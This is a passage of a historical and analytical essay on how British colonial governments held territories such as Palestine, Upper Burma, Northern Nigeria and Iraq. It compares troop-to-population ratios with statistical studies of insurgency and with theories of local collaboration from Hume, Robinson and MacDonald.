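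Haining, who commanded the army in Palestine, thought the bands were useful informants but considered official collaboration with them "unthinkable". Yet some of his officers were already lending the bands transport and sparing their villages from searches.

### What ended the revolt?

Black (2019), in *Book Review*, summarises the argument of Hughes's book that brutality and collective punishment crushed the revolt. Kessler stresses infighting among Palestinians. The historian Yehoshua Porath thought the peace bands contributed substantially to the rebels' defeat, while Hughes thinks they helped but did not win the war for the British.

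The order of events supports Hughes. Palestinians did not help the British in large numbers until late 1938, when the army was reaching its full strength. A band of 60 men could not have defeated thousands of rebels without the army. Many people who gave information did not belong to a band. Around Ramallah, 12 village headmen told the army they were tired of the rebels. Both the rebels and the army had taken men the villages needed for ploughing and the olive harvest. Soldiers summoned and warned other headmen who had failed to report rebels.

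But Dill had about as many soldiers in late 1936, and the revolt still returned within a year, so troop numbers alone cannot explain the outcome. He had fewer Arab informants, and the army had not yet put the same pressure on the villages. The political truce let the rebels keep their weapons, and the partition plan gave them a new reason to fight. These differences make 1936 an imperfect test, but it suggests that a large army needed either local information or a political settlement to keep control.

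People gave information partly because of rebel extortion and partly because of British force, as they had in Upper Burma. Their informing was poor evidence that they supported the government. A villager recorded in Jewish intelligence files said that his village obeyed the law and disliked the trouble the rebels brought, but still sympathised with them. Hughes thinks most Palestinians continued to support the Mufti.

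Britain's main political concession came in the White Paper of May 1939. According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia on Palestine, it limited Jewish immigration to 75,000 over five years, after which any more would require Arab consent. It also restricted land sales and promised an independent Palestine within ten years. By then the army had already broken most of the rebel bands, so the White Paper cannot explain their collapse over the winter. But Britain had abandoned partition in November 1938 and invited Arab leaders to talks in London, which may have persuaded some people to stop fighting and wait.

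The White Paper is a better explanation for why the revolt did not resume during the Second World War, but it is not the only one. The rebels had also lost many of their leaders and weapons, and France closed their refuge in Syria when the war began. Historians often put the number of Arabs killed in the revolt at about 5,000, many of them by other Arabs. About 500 Jews and 250 British also died.

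### Other differences from Iraq

Iraq had an Arab king and ministers who needed British support, while Palestine had no Arab government. Comparing the two countries does not isolate the effect of local cooperation, because they also differed in several other ways. Palestine was smaller, more urban and much easier for foreign journalists to visit, so bombing would have been less useful and more embarrassing there even with an Arab government in Jerusalem. The rebels could also retreat to Syria and Lebanon, which France ruled.

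Immigration also made the political problem harder. In Iraq, Britain could offer Arab politicians more power without giving up its main aims. In Palestine, an elected government would almost certainly have stopped Jewish immigration, which the mandate required Britain to allow. No Arab village could end the revolt by giving up its claim to decide who settled in the country, in the way that the Bani Huchaim could end a bombing by paying a tax.

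When Britain restricted Jewish immigration in 1939, it lost much of the cooperation it had received from Palestine's Jews. After the war, Jewish armed groups, some of whose members had trained as British auxiliaries, fought to end the restrictions. By 1947 Britain had about 100,000 soldiers and police in a country of fewer than two million people, and it left the following year.

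## The cases compared: troops per thousand subjects and what statistical studies find

Britain had fewer than two soldiers and policemen per thousand people in Palestine in 1929, and more than 25 per thousand ten years later. The change was smaller in the other five territories, but the garrison also grew during the revolts in India, Upper Burma and Iraq. The table gives troop numbers for the date in its first column. Ratios include soldiers and armed police where figures exist, and brackets mark ratios from other dates.

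| Territory and date | Population | Metropolitan troops | Other soldiers and armed police | Per thousand in quiet years | Per thousand at the peak of revolt | Main weapons and transport | Local rulers and officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1889 | 270 million | 72,000 | 152,000 Indian soldiers | 0.8 | 1.5 to 1.9 (1859) | Artillery, railways | Princes, judges and village officials kept |
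| Upper Burma, February 1887 | 3 million | about 6,900 | about 26,000, nearly all from India | 2.4 (all Burma, about 1900) | 11 to 12 | River steamers | Court abolished, headmen kept |
| Sudan, 1914–16 | 3.25 to 6 million | about 1,000 | about 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese | 3.1 to 5.7 | no comparable figure | Machine guns, gunboats, railway | Khalifa's government destroyed, sheikhs and religious leaders used |
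| Northern Nigeria, 1906 | 9 million | about 200 | 3,500 to 4,000 African | 0.4 | 0.4 | Maxims, light guns | Emirs, courts and tax collectors kept |
| Iraq, 1924 | 3 million | up to 3,200, some of them Indian | about 15,000 Levies and police | 6 | 21 (1920) | Aircraft | Ottoman government abolished, Arab king installed |
| Palestine, winter of 1938–39 | 1.45 million | 23,000 to 28,000, including British police | about 15,000 Jewish auxiliaries | 1.7 (1929) | 26 to 30 | Aircraft, later infantry | No Arab government, many Arab police disarmed |

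The Upper Burma row illustrates how the ratios are calculated. In February 1887 there were 27,859 soldiers and about 5,500 military police, or roughly 33,400 men, for a population of 3 million. This gives 11.1 per thousand, between four and five times the ratio for the whole of Burma in about 1900.

Small differences between territories mean little, because the rows do not all count the same people. India's figure leaves out the police, and adding 40,000 armed policemen would raise it from 0.8 to about 1.0. Iraq's peak figure covers only combat troops, and including the supply and medical services would raise it from 21 to 30. Iraq's figure for the quiet period combines battalions from 1924 with Levies and police from 1922, and omits the airmen and the Iraqi army.

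### What six cases can show

In quiet years, four of the six territories had fewer than 2.5 soldiers and armed police per thousand people. The United States in the 1990s had about that many police officers alone per thousand people. Revolts roughly doubled the ratio in India and multiplied it by at least fifteen in Palestine. Northern Nigeria is the exception, because the British put down the rising at Satiru by moving troops within the territory.

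Northern Nigeria had the lowest ratio of troops to subjects in the table, although its garrison had only a few Maxims and no railway to Kano. Iraq and Palestine had aircraft and the highest peak ratios. This comparison is poor evidence that aircraft failed to save troops, because Britain used air control where it expected trouble and wanted to save money. Without aircraft, those garrisons might have been even larger.

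India and Northern Nigeria, where the British kept the most local rulers and officials, had the fewest troops per thousand subjects in quiet times. If local rulers made no difference to the ratios, there would be a 1 in 15 chance of these two being the lowest. That suggests a link, but the two also had the largest populations, which could lower their ratios because an arsenal or a capital needs guards however many people live around it. The British may also have kept rulers mainly where those rulers were ready to submit. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of size, distance, date, weapons and cooperation, especially when all six are British and well known partly because of their revolts.

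A peak also reflects how many soldiers Britain could spare. Palestine's ratio was low in the summer of 1938, when Britain was keeping troops back for a possible European war, so it doesn't show that the country needed few troops. Analysts at the U.S. Army's Center for Army Analysis, who built a year-by-year database of more than 100 conflicts, say that troop numbers often keep rising after the army has largely defeated an insurgency. India's figure for 1859, when the fighting was ending, may be an example.

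### Algeria, 1954 to 1962

French Algeria is a useful later check because it was not a British colony and French forces had helicopters. By the usual estimates, France had about 50,000 soldiers there when the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, and more than 400,000 within three years. Algeria had about nine million Muslims and one million European settlers, so the larger force amounted to at least 44 soldiers per thousand Muslims, or 40 per thousand inhabitants, about twice Malaya's ratio.

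France also paid Algerian auxiliaries, the *harkis*, who numbered around 60,000 at their peak. Including them brings the total to about 51 per thousand Muslims. Other Algerians served in the regular army and in village defence groups. Helicopters could put infantry on a mountain ridge in minutes, and an electrified fence cut the FLN off from most of its men and supplies in Tunisia. By 1960 the French army had broken up most of the large rebel units inside the country.

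Algeria still became independent in July 1962. The war had divided France, and President de Gaulle had decided that Algeria was not worth keeping. France could send so many men only because it used conscripts, so the war affected families all over the country. The helicopters may have let France use fewer soldiers in each operation, but the garrison was denser than any in the table.

### Insurgencies since 1800

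*Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. It includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in which the rebels used guerrilla tactics. It counts a war as a government victory if the government destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. The great powers won nearly 81 per cent of their wars before the First World War but only 40 per cent afterwards. The rate for other states fell from 80 to 33 per cent, so the decline was not confined to empires.

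Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the fall to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies bought, demanded or stole most of their food and fodder where they fought. This was often brutal, but it brought soldiers into regular contact with villagers, from whom they learned who had power and who was feuding with whom. A mechanised army brings fuel and spare parts from home, needs many of its soldiers to run the machines, and usually lives on large bases, so it meets fewer civilians and learns less from them. If it then punishes the wrong people, some of them will join the rebels for protection.

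To measure mechanisation, Lyall and Wilson divided the number of soldiers in each army by the number of its armoured vehicles in the year before the war, then sorted the armies into four groups. An army of 100,000 with 100 vehicles has 1,000 soldiers per vehicle and falls in the least mechanised group. With 2,000 vehicles, it has 50 soldiers per vehicle and falls in the most mechanised. For wars after 1917, they estimate that moving from the least to the most mechanised group halves a government's chance of winning. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from a 7 to an 89 per cent fall. The pattern held when they allowed for differences between decades, so it does not only reflect armies having more vehicles in the years when rebels were also doing better.

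The measure leaves out aircraft, so it can't test air control. Lyall and Wilson also looked at helicopters in wars after 1945. They found that governments using more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while other governments won 41 of 103. This gap is hard to interpret because governments may have sent helicopters mainly to wars that were already difficult.

Their result for railways is closer to the colonial cases. Armies used railways in 22 of the 119 wars before the mechanised period, and did somewhat worse in those wars. Using railways is estimated to reduce the chance of victory by 18 per cent, but the interval around that estimate includes zero. If the effect is real, a railway like Kitchener's in Sudan had a hidden drawback, because soldiers who received their food by train had less reason to deal with the people along the way.

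Upper Burma fits the argument badly. British and Indian soldiers there travelled on foot or on horseback, yet they were short of information in 1886 because villagers feared the bands and misled the columns. Soldiers on foot can learn as little as soldiers in vehicles if it is dangerous for villagers to talk to them.

Lyall and Wilson also found that before 1918, after allowing for other differences, foreign occupiers did no worse against insurgents than governments fighting at home. After 1918, foreign occupiers were about 59 per cent less likely to win. Lyall and Wilson think nationalism explains this change, which would help explain the contrast between Northern Nigeria in 1906 and Palestine in 1938. Outside support for the rebels mattered at least as much. Britain, which fought 43 of the 286 wars, did better than the average of the other governments, so the six British cases may make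 colonies look easier to hold than they were for other empires.

The main weakness of this evidence for explaining the size of colonial garrisons is that a territory enters the data only after a revolt has become a serious war. Suppose machine guns prevented nine revolts out of ten. Only the tenth could appear among the 286 wars, and the government might well lose it. Lyall and Wilson therefore have good evidence that advanced equipment does not guarantee victory over guerrillas, but they cannot say how often it stopped people from rebelling.

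### Two American divisions in Iraq

To test whether soldiers in vehicles learn less, which national statistics could not show, Lyall and Wilson compared two US Army divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had 17,000 soldiers and 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles, or one vehicle for every ten soldiers. The 101st Air Assault Division had 20,000 soldiers and 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured, or one for every 68.

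| | 101st | 4th |
|---|---|---|
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Division's soldiers per thousand people | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Patrols per day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed during the tour | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th covers a task force of 35,000 that included the division. That force had about ten soldiers per thousand people, roughly three times the density of the 101st, but it patrolled less.

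Tips from Iraqis to the 101st rose from none in a typical week of May 2003 to about 150 a week by September and 370 by January. The division ran 40 to 90 patrols a day jointly with Iraqi forces, who knew the language. It suffered about five attacks a day, compared with an average of about 25 for American divisions in Iraq. The 4th had the highest known rate of any division. An Army inspector found that its soldiers were arresting whole villages because they could not tell who mattered. In Sharqat, a town on the boundary between the two divisions, the mayor asked for the 101st to take over both halves.

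The comparison supports the idea that foot patrols bring in information, but the two areas were not equally hostile. The 4th's area included Tikrit, the home region of Saddam Hussein and many of his generals. The 101st covered much of the Kurdish north, where most people had welcomed his fall and some 70,000 Kurdish fighters were already under arms. Counting those fighters would raise the ratio in its area from 3 to 14 troops per thousand people. The 101st also had more helicopters than the 4th, 161 to 96, which fits poorly with the view that helicopters are associated with failure.

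Much of the detail comes from the 101st's own records and from 25 soldiers and marines who answered a survey. Wilson had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans. He and Lyall call the comparison suggestive, not definitive. The 101st's results did not last long. A smaller force replaced it in early 2004, and most of the police in Mosul abandoned their posts when insurgents attacked that November.

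Casualties may be one reason why armies keep buying armour. The 101st got more information by walking among Iraqis, but lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th. A government that wants to hold a territory without losing many of its own soldiers may accept knowing less about it.

### Longer wars and civilian deaths

Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, reports that Smith and Toronto rejected Lyall and Wilson's conclusion about mechanisation outright in 2010, while later studies qualified it. One of those studies, Caverley and Sechser's *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (2017), shares much of the original argument. As Mehrl describes their view, mechanised armies lose touch with civilians, and their campaigns last longer. Such armies must either hit people indiscriminately or leave rebels largely alone.

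Mehrl tested a consequence of this. If soldiers in vehicles cannot tell rebels from civilians, their governments might kill more civilians. But armour also makes the government stronger, so it could need less violence to persuade people to cooperate. He used figures for conflicts between 1989 and 2016 and measured mechanisation as armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. He compared each conflict with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between conflicts, such as terrain.

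Mehrl found no clear link between mechanisation and the number of civilians that governments deliberately killed. His best estimate is that governments with armies near the top of the range of mechanisation killed about 80 fewer civilians a year than those with no armoured vehicles, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be an increase. Rebels killed 190 or 590 more civilians a year, depending on the statistical model, when the government was more mechanised. He thinks rebels who are losing ground turn to force because fewer people help them willingly. The bands in Upper Burma similarly murdered headmen who worked for the British.

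This weakens the claim that vehicles make governments more indiscriminate, but it does not overturn Lyall and Wilson's main result, because Mehrl did not study who won. It also adds a difficulty for a lightly staffed garrison, since better weapons may weaken the rebels but make villagers less safe unless the government has enough people on the spot to protect them.

### Twenty soldiers per thousand

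The benchmark of 20 soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants is usually attributed to Quinlivan, although his 1995 article described only six operations and set no required number. Of the six, only Malaya and Northern Ireland had that many. The Indian state of Punjab had 5.7 per thousand in its campaign against Sikh militants, and human rights groups accused its forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. American forces in the Dominican Republic in 1965 numbered 6.6 per thousand. Quinlivan argued that having enough troops was necessary for success but never guaranteed it.

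The figure became a political issue before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan published an update that applied 20 per thousand to Iraq's 25 million people, which gave 500,000 foreign troops. General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told Congress that the occupation would need several hundred thousand. The United States kept about 150,000 soldiers there in the first year, or 6 per thousand. In 2007 the total, counting Iraqi forces, reached about 20 per thousand, and violence fell sharply. But many Sunni tribes changed sides at about the same time, and the Americans began paying tens of thousands of their men, so the fall is weak evidence for the figure.

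The colonial cases do not support 20 troops per thousand inhabitants as a threshold for success. Britain defeated the bands in Upper Burma with 11 to 12 per thousand, while France left Algeria after deploying more than 40. In Palestine, Dill's force and the police together numbered about 20 per thousand late in 1936, by the usual estimate, and the revolt returned the next year. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the benchmark in 2011 on 171 campaigns since the First World War and found no evidence that success becomes much more likely at 20 per thousand.

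The Dupuy Institute, a military research organisation, had earlier compared the number of troops with the number of insurgents, the method Quinlivan had dismissed. In 83 cases since the Second World War, governments with more than ten soldiers per insurgent nearly always won, though many won with fewer. The British in Palestine broke the revolt with fewer than three soldiers and police per rebel, based on Corum's estimate of 15,000 rebels in 1938.

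A ratio of ten to one may also result from winning. Suppose a government has 20,000 soldiers against 5,000 rebels, a ratio of four to one. If 3,000 rebels go home because they think they are losing, the ratio rises to ten to one without the government adding any soldiers. A historian who counts the rebels near the end of the war would conclude that overwhelming numbers had defeated them.

Analysts have since looked for troop requirements that depend on the kind of war. Researchers at the U.S. Army's Center for Army Analysis found that more intense insurgencies took larger forces to defeat, so a single ratio for every territory makes little sense. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that protecting and controlling a population takes more troops than hunting rebels. But armies fighting abroad needed fewer troops when they tried to win people over than when they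 relied on coercion. This may be because cooperation reduces the need for soldiers, or because armies try persuasion mainly where people are already less hostile.

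## Why better weapons did not end the need for local cooperation

Armies may need fewer soldiers where the inhabitants cooperate. David Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) gives a general reason why even a government with machine guns would need that cooperation. Hume found it surprising that a few people govern many so easily, since the governed always have more force. He concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", and he applied this even to despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead the Mamluks, his soldiers, by their opinion.

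### Whose opinion mattered?

Hume used "opinion" mainly to mean two beliefs. One is that the government has a right to rule, often because it is old. The other, which he called opinion of interest, is that the government is useful and that no government that could easily replace it would be better. Opinion of interest makes a government very secure if most people hold it, or if it prevails "among those who have the force in their hands".

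On that view, a colonial government could rule without the approval of most of its subjects, but it needed the cooperation of its soldiers, as the British found when troops mutinied in India in 1857 and at Khartoum in 1924. It also needed the headmen, clerks and policemen who carried out its orders. These men, like the Arab police in Palestine, lived among the rest of the population, so ordinary subjects could weaken a government without fighting it by making life difficult for the people it employed.

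The British could not claim any ancient right to rule, though they borrowed some legitimacy from the emirs and princes they kept in office. The belief that nobody could easily replace them helped them more, but a single defeat could shake it. This helps to explain why Lugard worried so much about prestige after Satiru.

In another essay, *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued that people are nearly equal in bodily strength, so only consent could first have put them under a government. A Maxim gun made a handful of men stronger than a crowd, but a governor still needed the consent of the men who fired it, and in Northern Nigeria nearly all of them were African. The twentieth-century philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could free a ruler from this dependence.

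Hume considered fear secondary to opinion. A tyrant alone can hurt only a few people. His subjects fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders.

Whether a household refuses to pay tax also depends on what it expects its neighbours to do. Suppose each of 100 households owes 5 rupees, and a patrol can punish ten of those that refuse, costing each of the ten 20 rupees. If only ten refuse, each loses 20 rupees to save 5. If all 100 refuse, each has a one in ten chance of punishment and an expected loss of 2 rupees, so refusing is cheaper than paying. Refusing becomes the cheaper choice once more than 40 households refuse. A better-armed patrol that could punish 20 households would raise that threshold to 80, and one that could punish more than 25 would make refusing cost more than paying even if every household refused.

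Better weapons can make fear much more effective, but only if a patrol knows who refused to pay. If it punishes ten houses at random, a household that has paid is as likely to suffer as one that has not, so nobody has a reason to pay.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire around this kind of dependence in his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, and returned to it in 1986. He thought empire depended more on whether people in Asia and Africa worked with the Europeans or resisted them than on causes within Europe, the focus of most earlier theories. *Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022) says that collaboration, in Robinson's sense, made empire work both where Britain governed a territory and where it only had influence.

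According to the theory Brewer summarises in *Marxist Theories of Imperialism*, imperial governments wanted the largest return for the least cost and risk, so they preferred to influence a country through its own leaders and took it over only when that failed. European settlers were the easiest partners, since they shared the ruling country's culture and wanted to trade with it. In Africa and Asia the Europeans had to work with existing rulers and elites, and their demands often destabilised the governments they were relying on. The Europeans then had to either leave or take over and rebuild collaboration from the inside.

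Local partners supplied most of the staff and bore most of the costs. In return they could get office, income and protection from their rivals. Robinson described empire as a series of contracts. European powers made agreements with each other, such as the treaties dividing Africa, and with their collaborators, who had to keep some kind of bargain with the rest of the population. Xypolia's *Divide et Impera* describes this as a two-level arrangement, in which local elites dealt with Europeans on one side and with local interests and institutions on the other.

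An emir could find it hard to satisfy both the British and his subjects. Suppose he collects £100 in tax, gives a quarter to the British and keeps £75. If the British raise their share to half, as they did in Northern Nigeria, he keeps only £50 and has less reason to cooperate with them. To keep £75, he has to collect £150 from the same villages, which gives his subjects more reason to resent him.

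Robinson's example of Europeans demolishing local institutions was French Congo. By Richens's figures, it had nearly five times as many administrators per head as the average colony. One would expect a high number if officials had to do the work of local rulers, though one thinly populated colony proves little.

Robinson explained the end of empire in the same way. After 1940 the contracts broke down as nationalist movements grew and the European powers weakened relative to the United States and the Soviet Union, and empire became too expensive to maintain. To end the naval mutiny at Bombay in 1946, the British needed the help of Indian politicians who wanted them to leave India. *The colonial and postcolonial state* describes a later article by Robinson and Roger Louis on how the United States, working with Britain, pursued informal empire after the colonies became independent. Their article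 suggests that the loss of collaborators inside the colonies only partly explains the end of empire.

The theory can easily become circular if historians judge whether a colony had enough collaborators by whether it lasted. To avoid this, they need signs of failing cooperation, such as desertions or unpaid taxes, from before the government lost control. In Palestine, for example, British commanders reported disaffection among the Arab police in the summer of 1936, two years before the government lost most of the countryside.

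Brewer mainly criticises Robinson for taking Europe's drive to expand and its military advantage for granted, and explaining everything by conditions in the colonies. If imperial governments were weighing costs against benefits, a better gun or a cheaper steamship would have changed the bargain they could offer a local ruler. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010), by the economic historian David Landes, treats imperialism as a response to disparities of power, which somebody will always try to exploit. This is a better explanation of why Europeans attacked than of how they governed afterwards.

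### Cooperation, collaboration and coercion

Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, accept Robinson's thesis that empires could not have existed without local help, but call it something of a truism. They think he concentrated too much on elites, and their book also covers interpreters, clerks, guards, teachers, women and people with little access to power. It gives more weight to institutions that predated the Europeans. In the late eighteenth century, for example, the court of the Nizam of Hyderabad, in southern India, saw the first British envoys as possible clients. The Nizam would cooperate only if the British supplied troops he could use against his Indian enemies.

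Bührer and colleagues also object to the word "collaboration". Robinson may have meant it neutrally, but it reminds French and German readers of people who helped the Nazi occupation. In former colonies it suggests treason to the nation, even where no such nation existed at the time. "Cooperation" avoids that accusation and allows that the weaker side often had some bargaining power. But it can make an exploitative relationship sound friendly, and they think even "forced cooperation" is too mild for slavery.

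They use "collaboration" only for people who chose to serve an empire knowing that it would destroy the existing order. One possible example is Ghulam Husain Khan, who had worked for the rulers of Bengal and offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He described how the East India Company's misgovernment was draining the province of its wealth.

When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to enforce it with violence, and officials often pressured people into declaring their consent. The 1938 rally at Yatta illustrates why historians should distrust such displays.

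Some groups also helped the British because they were enemies of other groups. Xypolia argues that Britain deliberately divided its subjects, separating communities from one another and a cooperative elite from a resisting majority. Wood wanted regiments so alien to each other that they would fire on one another, which supports this argument. The rivalry between the Nashashibis and the Husaynis is weaker support, because it predated the revolt and the British only had to exploit it.

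Bührer and colleagues add that a colonial bureaucracy replaced chiefs and other traditional partners but lost touch with the population, and they count this replacement among the main causes of decolonisation. Lyall and Wilson made a similar argument about armies that travelled in vehicles. If both are right, a government could become better equipped and better organised while learning less about the people it ruled.

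### What weapons could not do

The most basic need was for people to use the weapons. In 1859 Britain struggled to fill even its own army, and in five of the six cases most of the soldiers and police came from outside Britain. Xypolia notes that most of the people working in the empire's armed forces and colonial services were local, and that local taxes paid most administrative costs.

A government also had to know who had done what. The police in Upper Burma hunted Ottama for years before a tip to a Burmese township officer led them to him. Without such information, soldiers could only punish at random or punish everyone.

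Soldiers could seize a farmer's grain once, but regular taxation required lists of who owed what, and in Bombay alone these had to cover more than a million people. Aircraft could burn a village's winter stores, but that left less to tax.

People also needed someone to settle their disputes over land, water, debt and marriage. If the government did not settle them, its enemies might, as rebel courts did in Palestine in 1938.

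Force was more useful for obtaining labour. Brewer says that Africans were willing to work if wages were high enough, and that in southern Africa force served to take their land and push wages down. But someone still had to choose the workers and make sure they came. In southeastern Nigeria the warrant chiefs did this when they ordered their neighbours to work on the roads.

Europeans could have done much of this work themselves, but it would have been extremely expensive. One British official for every 1,000 people in Northern Nigeria would have meant 9,000 officials, three times as many administrators as Britain, France and Belgium together had in all their African colonies in the late 1930s. Machine guns might protect officials on their rounds, but they did not reduce the time needed to hear lawsuits.

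The British would have needed someone to do the emirs' work in any case, but they may have kept the emirs partly as a matter of taste. Ruth First, a South African writer, thought the emirs appealed to the British partly because the emirs' courts reminded them of the Indian princes and kept ordinary people at a respectful distance.

### Ties with local elites

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald applies the argument about local partners to the conquest itself, asking why some invasions of Asian and African countries were easy and others ended in disaster. He thinks weapons cannot explain the difference, because Europeans had to move their armies over great distances, often left their best regiments at home, and faced opponents who knew the country. A theory that Europeans would win everywhere also does little to explain why some wars were so much harder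 than others.

He argues that conquest was easiest where the invader already had many ties with local elites and those elites had few ties with each other. Years of trade or diplomacy helped Europeans tell reliable partners from opportunists and made their own promises more believable. Local leaders who already dealt with each other could share the burden of resistance. He gives political will less weight, partly because a government's enthusiasm for a war often depends on how well the war is going.

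MacDonald tests this on British campaigns in India from 1798 to 1805, South Africa from 1842 to 1854 and Nigeria from 1884 to 1897. He also compares successes and failures within each region, including three Indian states. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) collects three reviews of the book and his reply. All three reviewers accept that local partners mattered but doubt parts of his explanation.

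Adria Lawrence asks why the ties had to exist before the war. In South Africa and Nigeria, the British seem to have made some of their alliances during the conquest. An invasion can also destroy trust, as French encroachment did in Morocco. The people most willing to help an invader may be marginal figures with little to offer. MacDonald replies that most collaborators had known the Europeans long before, and that Europeans could not build such relationships quickly. On the Eastern Cape frontier, for example, inexperienced British agents struggled to match their predecessors' relationships with chiefs.

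Lawrence also suggests that a united elite might surrender together instead of resisting together. Northern Nigeria fits this suggestion better than it fits MacDonald's theory. The emirates had established rulers and a common allegiance to Sokoto, yet their capitals fell within weeks in 1903, and most of their officials kept working afterwards. The Tiv, who had no king, resisted the British for years. Upper Burma is evidence against Lawrence's suggestion, because the king's government surrendered but much of its army refused to.

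Peter Liberman is more sympathetic to the weapons explanation. Nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, when Europeans had new rifles that were slow to reach Asia and Africa. He cannot think of a change in social ties that would have happened in so many places at once. Liberman's objection is a serious problem for MacDonald, because the Indian and South African campaigns MacDonald uses took place before the breech-loading rifle and the Maxim gun were in general use. Those campaigns show that Britain could conquer without these weapons, but not how much difference the weapons made later.

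Liberman also doubts that leaders failed to resist because they lacked information about each other. In Awadh in northern India, members of the royal family presumably knew each other well, but they fought over the succession and competed for British help. Their rivalry may have caused their weak ties, rather than the other way round. In the Niger Delta, the British had few earlier ties to local communities but still defeated them because they were divided, so Liberman thinks local divisions mattered more than ties to the invader.

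Michael Neiberg thinks MacDonald replaces one single-cause explanation with another. He points out that Britain won the Opium Wars mainly through better technology and organisation, and lost the American colonies despite having many loyal supporters there. MacDonald answers that rebellion had weakened China's government, that merchants on the coast had an interest in compromise, and that the loyalist help General Burgoyne expected in America in 1777 never arrived. These replies are plausible, but once the result is known, it is easy to find local ties that explain a victory or missing ties that explain a defeat. Neiberg wants historians to study how weapons and local alliances strengthened each other. Defeating Satiru, for example, took both British Maxim guns and the Sultan's help.

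### Was cooperation only fear?

People may have cooperated because the British had frightened them. If so, the British held the colonies with weapons, and headmen helped only because the weapons had worked. Good evidence supports this. Villages in Upper Burma turned against the bands after fines and deportations, the tribes near Samawah let the police count their sheep after the bombing, and Palestinians gave more information when the army was approaching full strength.

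Fear of the British may not fully explain why people cooperated with them. Many people in Upper Burma stopped cooperating in 1886, when the British were weak, which fits that explanation. But the Sultan of Sokoto helped the British in 1906 just after their defeat at Satiru, when they were at their weakest. He may have expected a relief force, but the rebels threatened him too, so his own interests explain his choice at least as well as fear does.

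Terror did not always reduce the number of troops needed either, since the harshest measures in Palestine came when the garrison was very large. Collective punishment can work without identifying the guilty, because it gives neighbours a reason to control each other. But it works only if they are able to do so, and at Samawah even some of the sheikhs were not.

The best evidence would come from quiet districts that lost their troops for an unrelated reason, such as a war elsewhere. If taxes stopped coming in soon after the soldiers left, fear was probably the main reason people had paid. Headmen who went on collecting taxes for years were probably not acting mainly out of fear, though they might have been afraid that the soldiers would return. It would therefore help to know whether they also volunteered information that nobody could have forced them to give.

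### Did colonial governments attempt too little to need more troops?

A government that collects few taxes and provides few services gives people fewer reasons to rebel. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst called colonial rule in Africa "administration on the cheap". On this view, garrisons were small because colonial governments did little governing.

In *Colonial taxation and government spending in British Africa, 1880-1940*, Frankema (2010) examines this idea in eight colonies. He asks how heavily each government taxed people, and how much it spent on health and education compared with administration, police, prisons and the army. What he calls a night watchman state typically taxes lightly and spends mainly on keeping order. It keeps taxes low partly to avoid provoking opposition that would require expensive military action. An extractive state also spends mainly on order, but takes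 as much revenue as it can.

Frankema measures the tax burden in working days. If *R* is tax revenue, *P* is the population and *w* is an unskilled man's daily wage in a town, the burden is *T* = *R* / (*P* × *w*). A colony that collects 2 million shillings from 1 million people who could earn 1 shilling a day has a burden of two days. The average for the eight colonies rose from 7.1 days in 1910 to 14.6 in 1938. Nigeria had the lightest burden in 1938, at 5 days, and Mauritius the heaviest, at 28. Frankema finds minimal government mainly in West Africa and more extraction in East Africa.

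Nigeria therefore had low taxes, and its northern half had the smallest garrison of the six cases in quiet years. But a man paying for himself, his wife and three children would still have owed 25 days' wages, or more in the countryside if wages there were lower than in the towns. Frankema's population figures are also uncertain, and if his revenue figures leave out what the emirs kept, they understate what people in the north paid.

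India fits the explanation less well. Its government surveyed fields, ran courts and taxed millions of people with a garrison that was small for its population. Even a government that asked for little needed people to collect it. Low ambition may also have resulted from weakness, if officials kept taxes down because they knew they could not enforce higher ones.

New taxes provide a way to test whether low demands explain small garrisons. The tax on men in southeastern Nigeria led to the Women's War within two years. That suggests that demands mattered, but the warrant chiefs who collected the tax were also unpopular. A better test would compare districts that paid the same tax, some through established rulers and others through men the British had appointed. If low demands alone explain small garrisons, both kinds of district should have needed about the same number of troops. If cooperation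 mattered as well, the districts with established rulers should have needed fewer.

### Rifles in other hands

Colonial governments may also have needed cooperation because, as Headrick argued, their lead in weapons did not last. In 1896, for example, Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa. MacDonald counts the battle as evidence against the weapons explanation, but Liberman points out that Menelik had collected an unusually large stock of modern rifles.

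The spread of rifles probably made revolts more expensive to defeat, as in Iraq in 1920. But governments depended on local people even where the gap in weapons was still wide. The military police in Upper Burma were far better armed than the bands, but still needed headmen to cut off the bands' food. The British had an even greater advantage over the rebels at Satiru, who fought with farm tools, yet they relied on the emirs more than any other colonial government in the six cases relied on local people.

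Italy used aircraft and poison gas when it invaded Ethiopia again in 1935. These weapons widened the gap in firepower once more, but they did not make the country easy to hold. Italy took the capital the following May. By most accounts it then needed a very large army to fight guerrillas, and it still did not control the whole country when British, Ethiopian and other forces drove it out in 1941.

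The British supplied some of the most dangerous modern weapons themselves. The Bengal sepoys, the 11th Sudanese and the Iraqi army of 1941 all used arms they had received in British service or with British help. The government had too few British soldiers, so it had to arm local men. It could not keep modern weapons out of local hands and still have a cheap garrison.

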